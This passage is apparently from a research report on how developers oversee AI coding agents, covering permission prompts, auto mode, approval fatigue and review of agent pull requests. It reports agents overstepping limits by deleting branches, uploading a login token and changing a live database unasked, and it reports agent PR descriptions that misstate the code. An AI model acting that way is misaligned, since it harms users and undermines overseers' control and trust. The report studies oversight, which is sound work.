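| Stopped the agent early | 11% of requests |
| Went back to a checkpoint | 15% of issues |

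Participants didn't go through the diff after a third of the responses that changed code. In most of those cases they had probably watched the agent work, seeing the edits in order, but watching text scroll past is a weak check on individual lines. Kumar and colleagues didn't analyse how long people spent on each activity because participants were thinking aloud as they worked, so the study has no figure for inspection time per line.

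The 10% rejection rate understates how often participants disliked the agent's changes. They often left unwanted changes in their files and asked for a fix in the next message. Of the requests for code changes, 52% asked the agent to correct a change it had already made. A company that counted clicks would probably record most of those edits as accepted. Acceptance rates were already a poor guide to whether people had inspected inline completions. For multi-file edits, they may not even show whether the person liked the code.

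Longer runs did make people more cautious. Participants cut short 39% of the responses in which the agent took more than three actions, compared with 9% of the shorter ones. This may be partly because a long run leaves more time to press stop, but one participant also said he was uncomfortable when the agent made edits and "I can't track exactly what and where".

METR ran its trial to test whether AI made experienced developers faster. It covered 246 tasks by 16 developers in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. When METR allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor and accepted less than 44% of what it generated. The figure excludes three developers who used their own subscriptions, and it is probably a share of lines, since Cursor's dashboard counts lines. When the developers didn't accept something, they tried another prompt or gave up and reverted the changes.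 One said he had "wasted at least an hour" on an issue before doing it without AI.

Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. METR did not report checking the first claim, and there is some reason to doubt it, because the same developers estimated that AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had added 19%. Screen recordings of 44 tasks are better evidence. In them, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task, the average length in the trial. METR counted testing separately, so the total time spent on checking was probably higher. The time per line can't be calculated without the number of lines per task.

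METR's figures aren't directly comparable to the 10% rejection rate at Microsoft. Kumar's team counted rejections immediately after each change, while METR's data probably cover every line that Cursor proposed. The stakes also differed, since METR's participants were finishing real contributions to projects with strict standards, and another developer usually reviewed the result. They were probably among the more careful readers of AI-generated code in 2025.

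A second METR study, which began in August 2025, involved 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published speed estimates from it, which it considers unreliable, but no figures on acceptance or reading. Many developers refused to do half their work without AI, or withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Some found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while the agent ran. In Kumar's sessions, people followed the agent live for 84% of their requests, even though Cursor let them work in parallel. Developers who no longer watch the agent have only the diff and the agent's own account to judge its work by.

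The third study, *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), asked people how well they understood the code afterwards. It recruited 20 students who used Copilot every week and had never used a coding agent. Each spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent that works through a web page, on tasks of the same type. With Copilot, they mostly asked its chat for code and then set up and ran the software themselves, whereas OpenHands did those steps for them. The study therefore compares judging one answer after another with judging a nearly finished job, and doesn't isolate the effect of diff size.

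Students completed 60% of the tasks correctly with the agent, OpenHands, and 25% with Copilot. Those who succeeded spent about 12.5 minutes of their own time with OpenHands, reading its output and writing requests, compared with 25 minutes with Copilot. But 55% said they understood Copilot's output better. On a scale from 1 (strong preference for Copilot) to 5 (strong preference for OpenHands), the average answer on understanding was 2.45. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07, against a threshold of 0.05), and the students reported their own understanding and were not tested on the code.

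The students' messages suggest why understanding might suffer. One asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and if so why. Another asked which folder the changes were in. A third hadn't expected "10 files to be created with more than 1000 lines each". With Copilot, however, one student found that "the bad code and errors" helped them understand the changes. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, which makes OpenHands. This is a reason for caution about the productivity results, but much less so about the finding on understanding, since it was unflattering to their own product.

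### One approval or several

One argument for approving everything at once is that the parts of a change often make sense only together. A notes box on an order form is useless if nothing stores the note, and a test for a new check can't pass until the check exists. The agent also ran its tests on the whole set of edits, so if the developer undoes one edit, she probably has a version of the program that nobody has run. Ten edits can be kept or undone in 1,024 combinations, and the agent has probably tried only one or two.

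By contrast, VS Code's lesson for learners recommends that if an agent makes ten changes to a file and one is wrong, the user keep nine and undo one. This is good advice when the wrong change is independent of the others, but that can be hard to tell from the diff, for the reasons above.

The argument against a single large approval is that an early mistake spreads. If the agent stores the note in the wrong place, it will have written the screen, the check and the test around that choice before she sees any of it. Kumar and colleagues found that when an agent's complete solution failed, participants had to understand the code, the reasoning behind it and the changes to the test files before they could fix anything. A developer who approves the storage first can correct it while it is still one small change.

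Of the 17 participants in Kumar's study who worked on issues from GitHub, ten pasted in the whole description and asked for a solution. The others divided the work into steps and checked each result before asking for the next. People who handed over the whole task succeeded on 38% of those issues, compared with 83% for people who worked in steps. Working in steps took an average of 11 requests per issue, compared with seven for handing over the whole task.

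The gap is large, but participants solved only 16 issues in total, so the 83% must be something like 10 out of 12, and two more failures would have reduced it to 67%. "Success" meant that the participant was satisfied enough to submit the change, possibly after some final configuration or tests, and nobody else judged the code. Participants also chose their own approach, and one explained that he trusted the agent with self-contained issues and guided it through those that touched several parts of the project. If others did the same, the people working in steps had the harder issues, and the true advantage of working in steps is bigger than the gap suggests.

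The developers' involvement, rather than the size of what they approved, may explain some of the success. Those who worked in steps read the existing code on more of their issues, and their requests for code changes more often included their own knowledge, such as a project's conventions. Across both groups, participants succeeded on 11 of the 14 issues where they wrote some code by hand, but on five of the 15 where they wrote none. Working in steps gives a person more chances to contribute, so the effects of involvement and size are hard to separate.

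Chen's results seem to point the other way, since the students did better when the agent handled more of the job. But Chen's team compared two tools, and much of the agent's advantage came from chores such as installing the right software. Kumar's team compared two ways of using the same tool, with people who knew the project and could tell the agent things that weren't in the issue. A newcomer has less to add between steps, so she may lose little by handing over the whole task, though she might understand less of the result.

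Agents have improved a great deal since then, which weakens the case for steps if their main purpose is to catch mistakes. Some professionals still keep the unit small. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers working on production software for large organisations usually gave agents only small, well-defined tasks, which one participant said took the agent a "few dozen seconds to a minute". The study wasn't designed to measure how common this is, and its participants may not be typical.

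That parts belong together is a good argument against approving hunk by hunk, but it doesn't require approving a whole feature at once. For the courier note, the developer could ask for the storage and its test, run them, then ask for the length check, and leave the box on the form until last. Each step would be small enough to read and would work when she ran it. But she would have to stay at her desk and decide where each step ends, which she can do only if she already has some idea of how the feature should be built.

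## Claude Code's permission prompts: approving commands and plans

Developers who want an agent to work in small steps usually have to ask for them. Until August 2026, most Claude Code users got them by default through permission prompts, each covering one command or file write. The evidence suggests that many users didn't look closely even at these small units, which suggests that larger units aren't the only reason people review less closely.

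### What a prompt shows

Manual mode asks for approval more often than Claude Code's other permission modes. According to Anthropic, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It doesn't ask before reading files or running certain commands, such as those that list a folder or search for a word.

Suppose the shop's developer asks for the courier note in Manual mode. The agent reads the order form without asking, but asks before changing each of the four files. Before running the project's tests, it shows her a short description, "Run the test suite", with the command, npm test, below it. She can say yes, say yes and tell Claude Code not to ask again about that kind of command, say yes and switch to auto mode, or say no. If she says no and adds a comment, the agent treats the comment as her reason and continues working, but if she adds none, it stops.

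A short permission prompt can cover a large action. `npm test` runs whatever tests the project contains, and the agent may have rewritten one of them a minute earlier. To know what she is approving, the developer has to remember what else has changed or open another file. Some prompts are also long, since Claude Code always asks about commands of more than 10,000 characters. At the 35 characters a line assumed earlier for the courier note, 10,000 characters is about 285 lines, nearly five times the size of the whole feature.

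Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives examples from inside the company of the accidents that prompts are meant to prevent. Agents had misread an instruction and deleted branches, or separate lines of work, from a shared copy of a project. One had uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and another had tried to change the structure of a live database. The agents were trying to help but went further than the user intended. Such commands can look like sensible problem-solving, so a quick check for something alarming may not catch them. The developer has to compare each command with what she asked for.

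### One yes for many actions

A developer who gets tired of the questions has several ways to answer many of them at once:

| Choice | What it lets through | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | One action | Once |
| "Don't ask again" for a command | Every command that fits a pattern, anywhere in the project | Until she removes the rule |
| "Don't ask again" for a file edit | Later file edits | Until the session ends |
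| A rule she writes herself | Whatever fits the rule | Until she removes it |
| Accept-edits mode | File edits and common file commands, including deletions, in her working folder | While the mode is on |
| Bypass mode | Nearly everything | While the mode is on |

In the courier example, "don't ask again" would save a rule for every command that begins with npm test. Claude Code offers the option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow, so the user can see what she is approving. But if the agent joined several commands into one, a single key press can save up to five rules. Teams can also store permission settings with their shared code, so a rule also applies to colleagues who never saw a prompt.

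Anthropic reported in August that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing commands. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" also lets the agent run any Python program it writes, so Anthropic considers it practically the same as allowing everything. The report doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule.

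Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. That figure is harder to interpret because it groups people who once saved a rule for running tests with people who switched off every prompt. A clearer figure is the 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode. The documentation recommends this mode only in isolated environments where Claude Code can't do damage, but Anthropic didn't report how many of those sessions ran in such environments.

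Many users had therefore enlarged the unit of approval themselves while the default was still one prompt per action. The approval rate doesn't reflect this because it counts only the prompts that appeared. If a developer approves ten prompts and saves a rule under which the agent runs 200 more commands, the log contains ten decisions for 210 actions.

### Why people reject plans and approve commands

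In March, Anthropic said that users accepted 93% of permission prompts and described the result as approval fatigue. By August the figure was 97%, so the rejection rate had more than halved, from 7% to 3%. Anthropic published both figures without explaining how it counted, and Claude Code's users and models were changing in the meantime. Saved rules should have lowered the acceptance rate, since they remove prompts for routine commands and leave those for unusual ones. Either the agents proposed fewer commands that people objected to, or people became less likely to object to the same commands.

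The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. In plan mode, the agent reads the project and may run commands to explore it, but it normally can't edit the code until the developer approves a written plan. For the courier note, the plan might give the note its own field in the order, limit it to 200 characters, show a box on the form and add a test. She can approve the plan and switch to auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or tell the agent to keep planning. She can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it.

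A plan is a much larger unit than a command because it settles the approach to the whole task. Choosing the first of those options also removes the later prompts about individual actions. People reject 13 times as many plans as commands, the opposite of what we would expect if size alone weakened oversight.

One explanation is that people inspect well when they can judge what they are shown. A plan is written in sentences and arrives when the agent has stopped and is waiting. It also concerns what the developer wanted, so she can compare it with what she had in mind, as programmers in acceleration mode did when they accepted completions at a glance. She may have no opinion about a command that installs software. Anthropic also takes the gap to mean that people scrutinise plans more often.

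The difference could also arise if developers paid equal attention to commands and plans. Most commands are harmless, and developers rarely have a reason to refuse to run the tests. Plans are partly a matter of taste, since there are several decent ways to store a courier note, for example. Developers also choose "Keep planning" to ask for small changes, so someone who likes most of a plan can be counted in the 39%. In Kumar's study of Cursor, people who wanted small changes to finished code often didn't reject it. People who use plan mode may also be the ones who most want a say.

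The rejection rates alone can't distinguish between the two explanations, but the 39% figure does show that people don't approve everything Claude Code proposes.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of how well people read commands. It replaced one of their permission prompts with a dangerous command, which never ran, whatever they answered. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

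The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode, in which an automated check decides instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. A check that blocked everything would score 100%, so the rate at which auto mode blocks harmless actions also matters. In March, Anthropic reported that an earlier version had wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions.

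Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This is the study's best evidence for approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic didn't report how the vendor chose when to show it, and people who got through that many prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. Fatigue during the session also can't explain most of the failures, because testers let through about 83% of the commands even early on. Perhaps they had stopped reading prompts long before the study, didn't recognise the danger, or assumed that nothing in a test could matter.

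Most of the 3% of prompts that users reject are probably for harmless commands they didn't want. If users caught dangerous commands only as often as the testers did, 13.6% of the time, and rejected nothing else, 22% of all prompts would have to be dangerous to produce a 3% rejection rate, which isn't plausible. Some testers clearly did notice the danger, since their catch rate was more than four times the ordinary rejection rate. The 5% catch rate after 50 prompts is much closer to the ordinary rejection rate, and some of those testers may have said no for unrelated reasons.

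The study probably made people look worse at judging commands than they are at work. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, and the code was unfamiliar, so they had less idea which commands belonged there. They were also professional testers, and Anthropic didn't say how many of them used coding agents in their jobs.

Other features of the test probably helped the testers catch more dangerous commands. People may be more careful than usual when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous, whereas the accidents in its own log looked like reasonable steps. Every tester also got a dangerous command within one session, while a developer may go weeks without one and has more time to get used to every command being safe to approve. It's hard to say how these effects balance. The true catch rate for developers on their own projects could well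 be two or three times higher, but they would still miss most dangerous commands.

Since Anthropic was testing its own product, it would help if someone else repeated the study, ideally with people doing their real jobs. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies that use agents, in which reviewers receive wrong but harmless proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect. Such a test would remove the objection about unfamiliar work. The paper also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject or edit a proposal. It argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy than the company's policy states.

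Anthropic's analysis of sessions from May and June 2026 is the closest thing to evidence from real work. It covers sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that permit this use of their data. A model scored how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The agent had done serious harm that nobody had explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

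Harmful actions happened under manual approval even though these users had something to lose. But the comparison between the modes is weaker than it looks, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions and so depend on what the safety systems flag in each mode. Anthropic also recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where harmful actions can do more damage. Users who follow that advice will raise the manual figure even if they read every prompt.

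### Watching and interrupting

Developers who no longer approve each action may still be watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how habits changed with experience among people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

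Anthropic interpreted the two trends as a change in strategy. New users check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. The view has some merit, since someone who follows the general direction of the work can focus on how the courier note is stored and ignore the fifth run of the tests.

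The figures don't show that experienced users catch as much, though. Anthropic pointed out that they may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the old default pushed newcomers towards approving. The most experienced users were also unusual, since reaching 750 sessions in the five months before publication took about five a day, including weekends. Some of the extra interruptions may be refusals, because a user who has switched off the prompts has to press stop to refuse an action.

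The reasons for interrupting are not mainly about danger. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and these were the common ones:

| Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
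| They had changed their minds about the task | 5% |

Some of the corrections may have stopped something harmful, but most of this list is about getting the work done. Interrupting works for an agent that spends ten minutes going the wrong way, but not for a command that deletes a folder in less than a second, because the folder is gone before the developer can read the command.

An independent data set shows a similar pattern, with a smaller role for interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate was stable over time. They objected much more often once the agent had finished. After about 46% of prompts, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected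 its work or reported a failure. A language model classified the messages, and people who volunteer their logs may not be typical, but these users were evidently paying attention to the results.

People may have objected only to problems they could see. They objected at about the same rate whether the agent had written nearly all of the committed code or shared the work with a person. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second. Differences between the projects could explain part of that gap, but the results would also fit people complaining about a broken order form, which they notice when they open it, and missing a security hole.

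Agents can also return a decision to the developer by asking a question. Anthropic found that Claude did this more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks, and that 35% of its stops offered a choice between approaches. Like a plan, such a question comes rarely and concerns something the developer probably has an opinion on. Baumann and colleagues found far fewer of these stops, at about 3% of turns, and concluded that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to ask for guidance.

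### How the automatic check became the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode, an alternative to both permission prompts and bypass mode, on 24 March as a preview for Team plan customers. It became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July and the default on most plans in August. By November, Anthropic had made it the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations under American health-privacy rules. Users can still choose Manual mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

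Other products were also using automatic reviewers by then. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents in late May and early June. One was OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which had a similar feature that users could switch on for a whole session. When the researchers selected "Needs approval" in Anthropic's Claude app, it still created an email draft without asking them, so users can't be sure from such a setting which actions they will be asked to approve.

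The argument for making auto mode the default compared it with how people actually handle permission prompts, and some outsiders found it convincing. The independent developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval, and wrote that clicking OK every few steps is "clearly not going to result in safe behavior". But in March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully, and that it is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

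The tester study doesn't contradict that statement, because it measured people clicking through prompts in a test environment, not engineers checking changes to systems they run. Anthropic repeated the advice in August, recommending that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. No published figure shows how much careful reviewers catch.

Some users go back to approving by hand when more is at stake. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer accounts, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode to work on live infrastructure and verifies each call. An engineer at Nuro, which makes self-driving technology, does the same before Claude posts code reviews in his name. Both men read a few prompts that they expect to matter, which is closer to judging a plan than to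 answering the hundredth prompt of the day. They probably catch more than the testers did.

But this works only if the developer knows beforehand that a session is dangerous. The branch deletions in Anthropic's log came from a routine request to clean up old branches, and nobody would have switched to manual review for that.

The Nuro engineer had earlier built a system that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. If people tire because there are too many prompts, this is the obvious remedy, since it removes most of them and still leaves the sensitive decisions to a person. Auto mode goes further. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user directly, and auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer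 between interruptions than under the old default.

Longer runs also weaken the argument that watching has replaced approving. The Nuro engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. Nobody approved its actions or was awake to interrupt it. Anthropic says that people who use auto mode on its business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, though keen adopters may already have been more productive. Someone has to read each of those pull requests unless the team has a rule that merges them without review.

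## Background agents: approving a whole pull request

A developer can choose to leave Claude Code running overnight, but background agents are designed to run unattended. The developer hands one a task, does something else, and reviews the result as a single pull request.

### One task, from request to merge

Suppose the developer gives the courier note to GitHub's Copilot coding agent, which GitHub now calls Copilot cloud agent. She writes an issue that describes the notes box and its 200-character limit, then assigns it to Copilot. Copilot works on a temporary machine in the cloud, in a branch whose name begins with "copilot/". According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), Copilot opens a pull request, pushes its changes and then requests a review. The pull request begins as a draft, which GitHub won't merge until somebody marks it as ready.

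The project's CI doesn't start automatically at this point. A person first has to click a button labelled "Approve and run workflows". According to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, because the automated builds and tests may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's documentation advises the person to inspect the changes first, especially any to the workflow files, so she is supposed to read the diff before she knows whether CI passes. The button is in effect a broad permission prompt, because one click runs whatever the project's build scripts and tests contain. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to remove this step, which gets test results sooner but gives up some protection.

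If something is wrong, she can edit the branch herself or ask the agent to revise the pull request by mentioning @copilot in a comment. Since August 2025, the agent has acted only on comments that mention it and come from someone with write access, so colleagues can discuss the changes without triggering more edits.

In July 2025, GitHub didn't let the person who requested the work approve the pull request if the project required approvals. Under the current rule, in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the requester can approve it, but that approval doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer must approve it too. Without this rule, one person could request a change and approve it alone, even on a team that wanted two people to see every change.

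The rule applies only where a project requires approvals. If the shop has one developer and no such requirement, she can merge the courier note without anyone else's approval.

The other reviewer no longer has to be a person. On 27 August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot code review, its automated reviewer, to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own agent. On 1 September, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let the reviewer submit an approval that counts towards the required number. The setting is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and new commits cancel the approval. The announcement mentions no exception for code from Copilot's own agent. If a team that requires one approval can combine the two features, the only person involved may be the one who asked the agent for the change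 and merged it.

OpenAI's Codex, Cognition's Devin, Google's Jules and Anthropic's Claude Code also produce pull requests, though not always under their own names. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) identifies Devin's pull requests by its bot account, Codex's by their branch names, and Claude Code's by a line that credits Claude as co-author. Without such clues, a pull request that an agent opens through a developer's account looks like the developer's own work.

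*Who Approved This?* (2026) examined a private project at a financial technology startup, where agents acted through people's accounts and the company used review records to show compliance. If an agent can use a person's account, an approval under that person's name is weak evidence that they gave it.

### What the reviewer gets instead of having watched

A reviewer who didn't watch the agent work has its description of the change, the test results, the session logs and the finished diff. She probably reads the description first, but the agent wrote it and may also have written the tests. The logs could fill gaps left by the diff, though reading them takes some of the time she meant to save.

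Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, compared the descriptions that five agents wrote for 33,596 pull requests. They counted headings, lists, code blocks, emoji and polite phrases per 1,000 characters, and also recorded the size of each change and the style of its title. Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists. Its pull requests were also merged or closed fastest, a median of about a minute after opening, compared with 13 hours for Copilot. The researchers concluded that more structured descriptions go together with faster reviewer responses and faster completion.

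Watanabe and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their 33,596 pull requests might suggest, because it rests on differences between five agents. They make no causal claim, and they point out that Codex's changes may have been simpler or better. People also use the tools differently. Codex can show a user the finished diff before she opens a pull request, so she may have read it all before the measured time begins. If she merges the pull request within a minute, she may have spent 20 minutes reviewing it beforehand or not reviewed it at all.

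A well-organised description can also be wrong. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of agents' pull requests whose descriptions didn't match the code. Projects accepted these pull requests less often and took longer to merge them, so some reviewers evidently notice the mismatch or other problems that come with it.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries who had reviewed code and had some exposure to AI-written pull requests. Few would reject a change just because AI wrote it. Their willingness to spend time on one depended on whether it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, and checks beyond CI. They also wanted a contributor who answered questions and a person who would maintain the code after it was merged. An agent can write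 a plausible reason in seconds, but a person has to take responsibility for maintaining the code. Respondents were describing their own behaviour, partly in response to invented scenarios, so their everyday reviews may be less demanding.

Tests written by the agent don't seem to help much with acceptance. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, found that pull requests containing tests were larger and took longer to complete, but were merged at largely similar rates. Reviewers may have given the tests little weight, or agents may have written tests mainly for harder changes. Some developers merge agents' pull requests without running CI at all. According to *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026), this was more common among developers on the edge of a project, who probably know it least, than among its core members.

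### How often people leave a trace

Much of the public evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset that Hao Li, Haoxiang Zhang and Ahmed Hassan released in 2025. It contains more than 932,000 GitHub pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Many studies use a smaller part of it, the 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars (bookmarks that indicate popularity). This part ends on 1 August 2025, only a few months after several of the agents came out.

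Duma and colleagues found no recorded human participation in 28,246 of these pull requests, or 84.1%. Most had no review comments of any kind, and on the others only AI reviewers had commented. The researchers also compared agents' and people's pull requests in projects that had both. The shares below come from their counts:

| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests, all 2,807 projects | Agents' pull requests, projects with both | People's pull requests, projects with both |
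|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People only | 3.9% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| People and AI | 12.0% | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| **No person recorded** | **84.1%** | **69.9%** | **69.2%** |
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |

The last two columns show that, in the same projects, people left no trace on 70% of agents' pull requests and 69% of those written by people. This makes it doubtful that the 84% figure reflects a collapse of oversight. Open-source developers were already merging a lot of code without anyone else writing anything about it. The researchers didn't control for the size or difficulty of the changes, so the similar rates don't necessarily mean that people took equal care with both.

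In those projects, however, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Duma's team classed the remaining comments as human review, but these included "lgtm" (looks good to me) and "thanks" as well as detailed criticism. So a pull request can count as having human participation even if nobody evaluated the code.

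Duma and colleagues warn that maintainers, the people who run a project, may read a pull request without commenting. Their method probably also missed some recorded reviews. AIDev stores comments in three tables, for general discussion, formal reviews and comments on particular lines. Duma's team analysed 39,122 comments, the same number as in the first table, which suggests that they didn't use the other two. Watanabe's team used all three, excluded bots, and found comments on 7,408 of the same 33,596 pull requests, or 22%. By either count, people commented on fewer than a quarter of the pull requests.

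Comment rates also vary widely between agents. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran (2026), in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects*, counted 21,799 Codex pull requests in the same data, about 65% of the total. Of these, 98.2% had no review comments, compared with 90.6% across all agents. This implies that roughly 23% of the other four agents' pull requests received comments. Most of what AIDev shows about "AI pull requests" in mid-2025 is therefore about people using Codex, who may well have read the code elsewhere.

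Developers seem to have since started treating agents' pull requests much like people's. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) collected the full histories of projects from a different dataset. They found that more than half of the agent pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for people's pull requests.

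Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a study by Yu and others, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real, since a project might ensure that somebody reviews every agent pull request while each reviewer pays less and less attention to them. The 14% figure measures how often a review took place, but not how long it lasted.

### One person per pull request

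When a person is involved in an agent's pull request, there is usually only one. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, analysed 25,264 merged or closed pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from May to July 2025. They report that one developer both reviewed and committed code in 78.9% of them, although they count 19,488 such pull requests, which is 77.1% of the total. In another 9.8%, one person reviewed the agent's work and added no code. Larger projects involved several people more often, but one person was still most common.

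Raida told Help Net Security (*Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, 2026) that even in small teams with more than 30 agent pull requests, most still went through a single reviewer. Projects with up to five contributors averaged 50.2 agent pull requests in the three months, although the typical project had one or two.

Help Net Security described the usual case as a developer who reads the agent's code, fixes what needs fixing and merges it. Raida and Hou's method can't show that the developer read or fixed the code. They counted anyone who commented on, merged or closed a pull request as a participant, and anyone named on a commit as a committer, unless the commit showed signs of an agent. If Codex's changes were committed under a developer's name and she then merged them, she would probably count as both participant and committer, even if she hadn't read or fixed anything.

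*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) supports this doubt with a manual review of the histories of 364 merged agent pull requests. In 288 of them (79.1%), the researchers found no feedback that led to changes and no commits by a reviewer. People asked for changes in 28 cases and added code themselves in another 28, almost always on pull requests by Copilot or Devin. The researchers found only one such case among 167 Codex pull requests and none for Claude Code. So the typical merged pull request probably involved only one person, who accepted it unchanged.

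*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed developers' pull requests as Anthropic's model Fable 5 became available, was withdrawn and came back. Of 2,019 sampled pull requests, 95% were merged by their own author, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour and didn't change much with the model. These records show which account merged a pull request, but not who read the diff.

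Raida and Hou's merge rates don't establish whether a second reviewer makes a difference. Raida told Help Net Security that projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests with a single reviewer and 80.3% of those that involved several people. But the two groups contained a different mix of work, with new features the most common type in the first and fixes in the second. A merge also shows only that somebody accepted the code. If a second reviewer persuades the author to fix a bug before merging, the software improves but the merge rate doesn't change.

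For the same reason, a higher merge rate doesn't prove that the reviewing was better. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only AI reviewers had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those with only human comments. The study suggests that human involvement improves the outcome, but a simpler explanation is that maintainers comment on the pull requests they want, and those with only bot comments had often been abandoned.

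Relying on a single reviewer is more worrying when the contributor comes from outside the project. On code written without AI, newcomers usually get more comments and wait longer. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found the reverse for pull requests that people wrote with AI. Contributions from developers with little history in the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, and most had no explicit review. If that pattern is common, newcomers now get less help from reviewers than core members do.

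Asking somebody else to approve a pull request makes a difference. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 pull requests by agents with 953 by people, all meant to make software faster. A third party approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's, but approved pull requests merged at the same rate in both groups. In one example from the study, a change to a project called crewAI stalled under a bot's account while waiting for approval. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the deletion in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

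The lines were identical, so the agent's version was no worse. People may have ignored it because no colleague was waiting for an answer. When the developer who ran the agent could merge its work herself, as was common with Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, projects accepted the changes much as they would a maintainer's own. The acceptance rate therefore depends heavily on who can merge the changes.

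### Why the studies disagree

Studies contradict each other on whether agents' pull requests are larger than people's, whether projects accept them more readily and whether they attract more discussion, partly because the studies sample different mixes of agents. In Watanabe's data, Claude Code and Copilot made large changes, while Codex made small ones. In the data of Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, Copilot's pull requests averaged 1.31 human comments across the types of task and Codex's 0.05. A sample dominated by Codex will show small changes that projects quickly accept without discussion, and one dominated by Copilot will show nearly the opposite.

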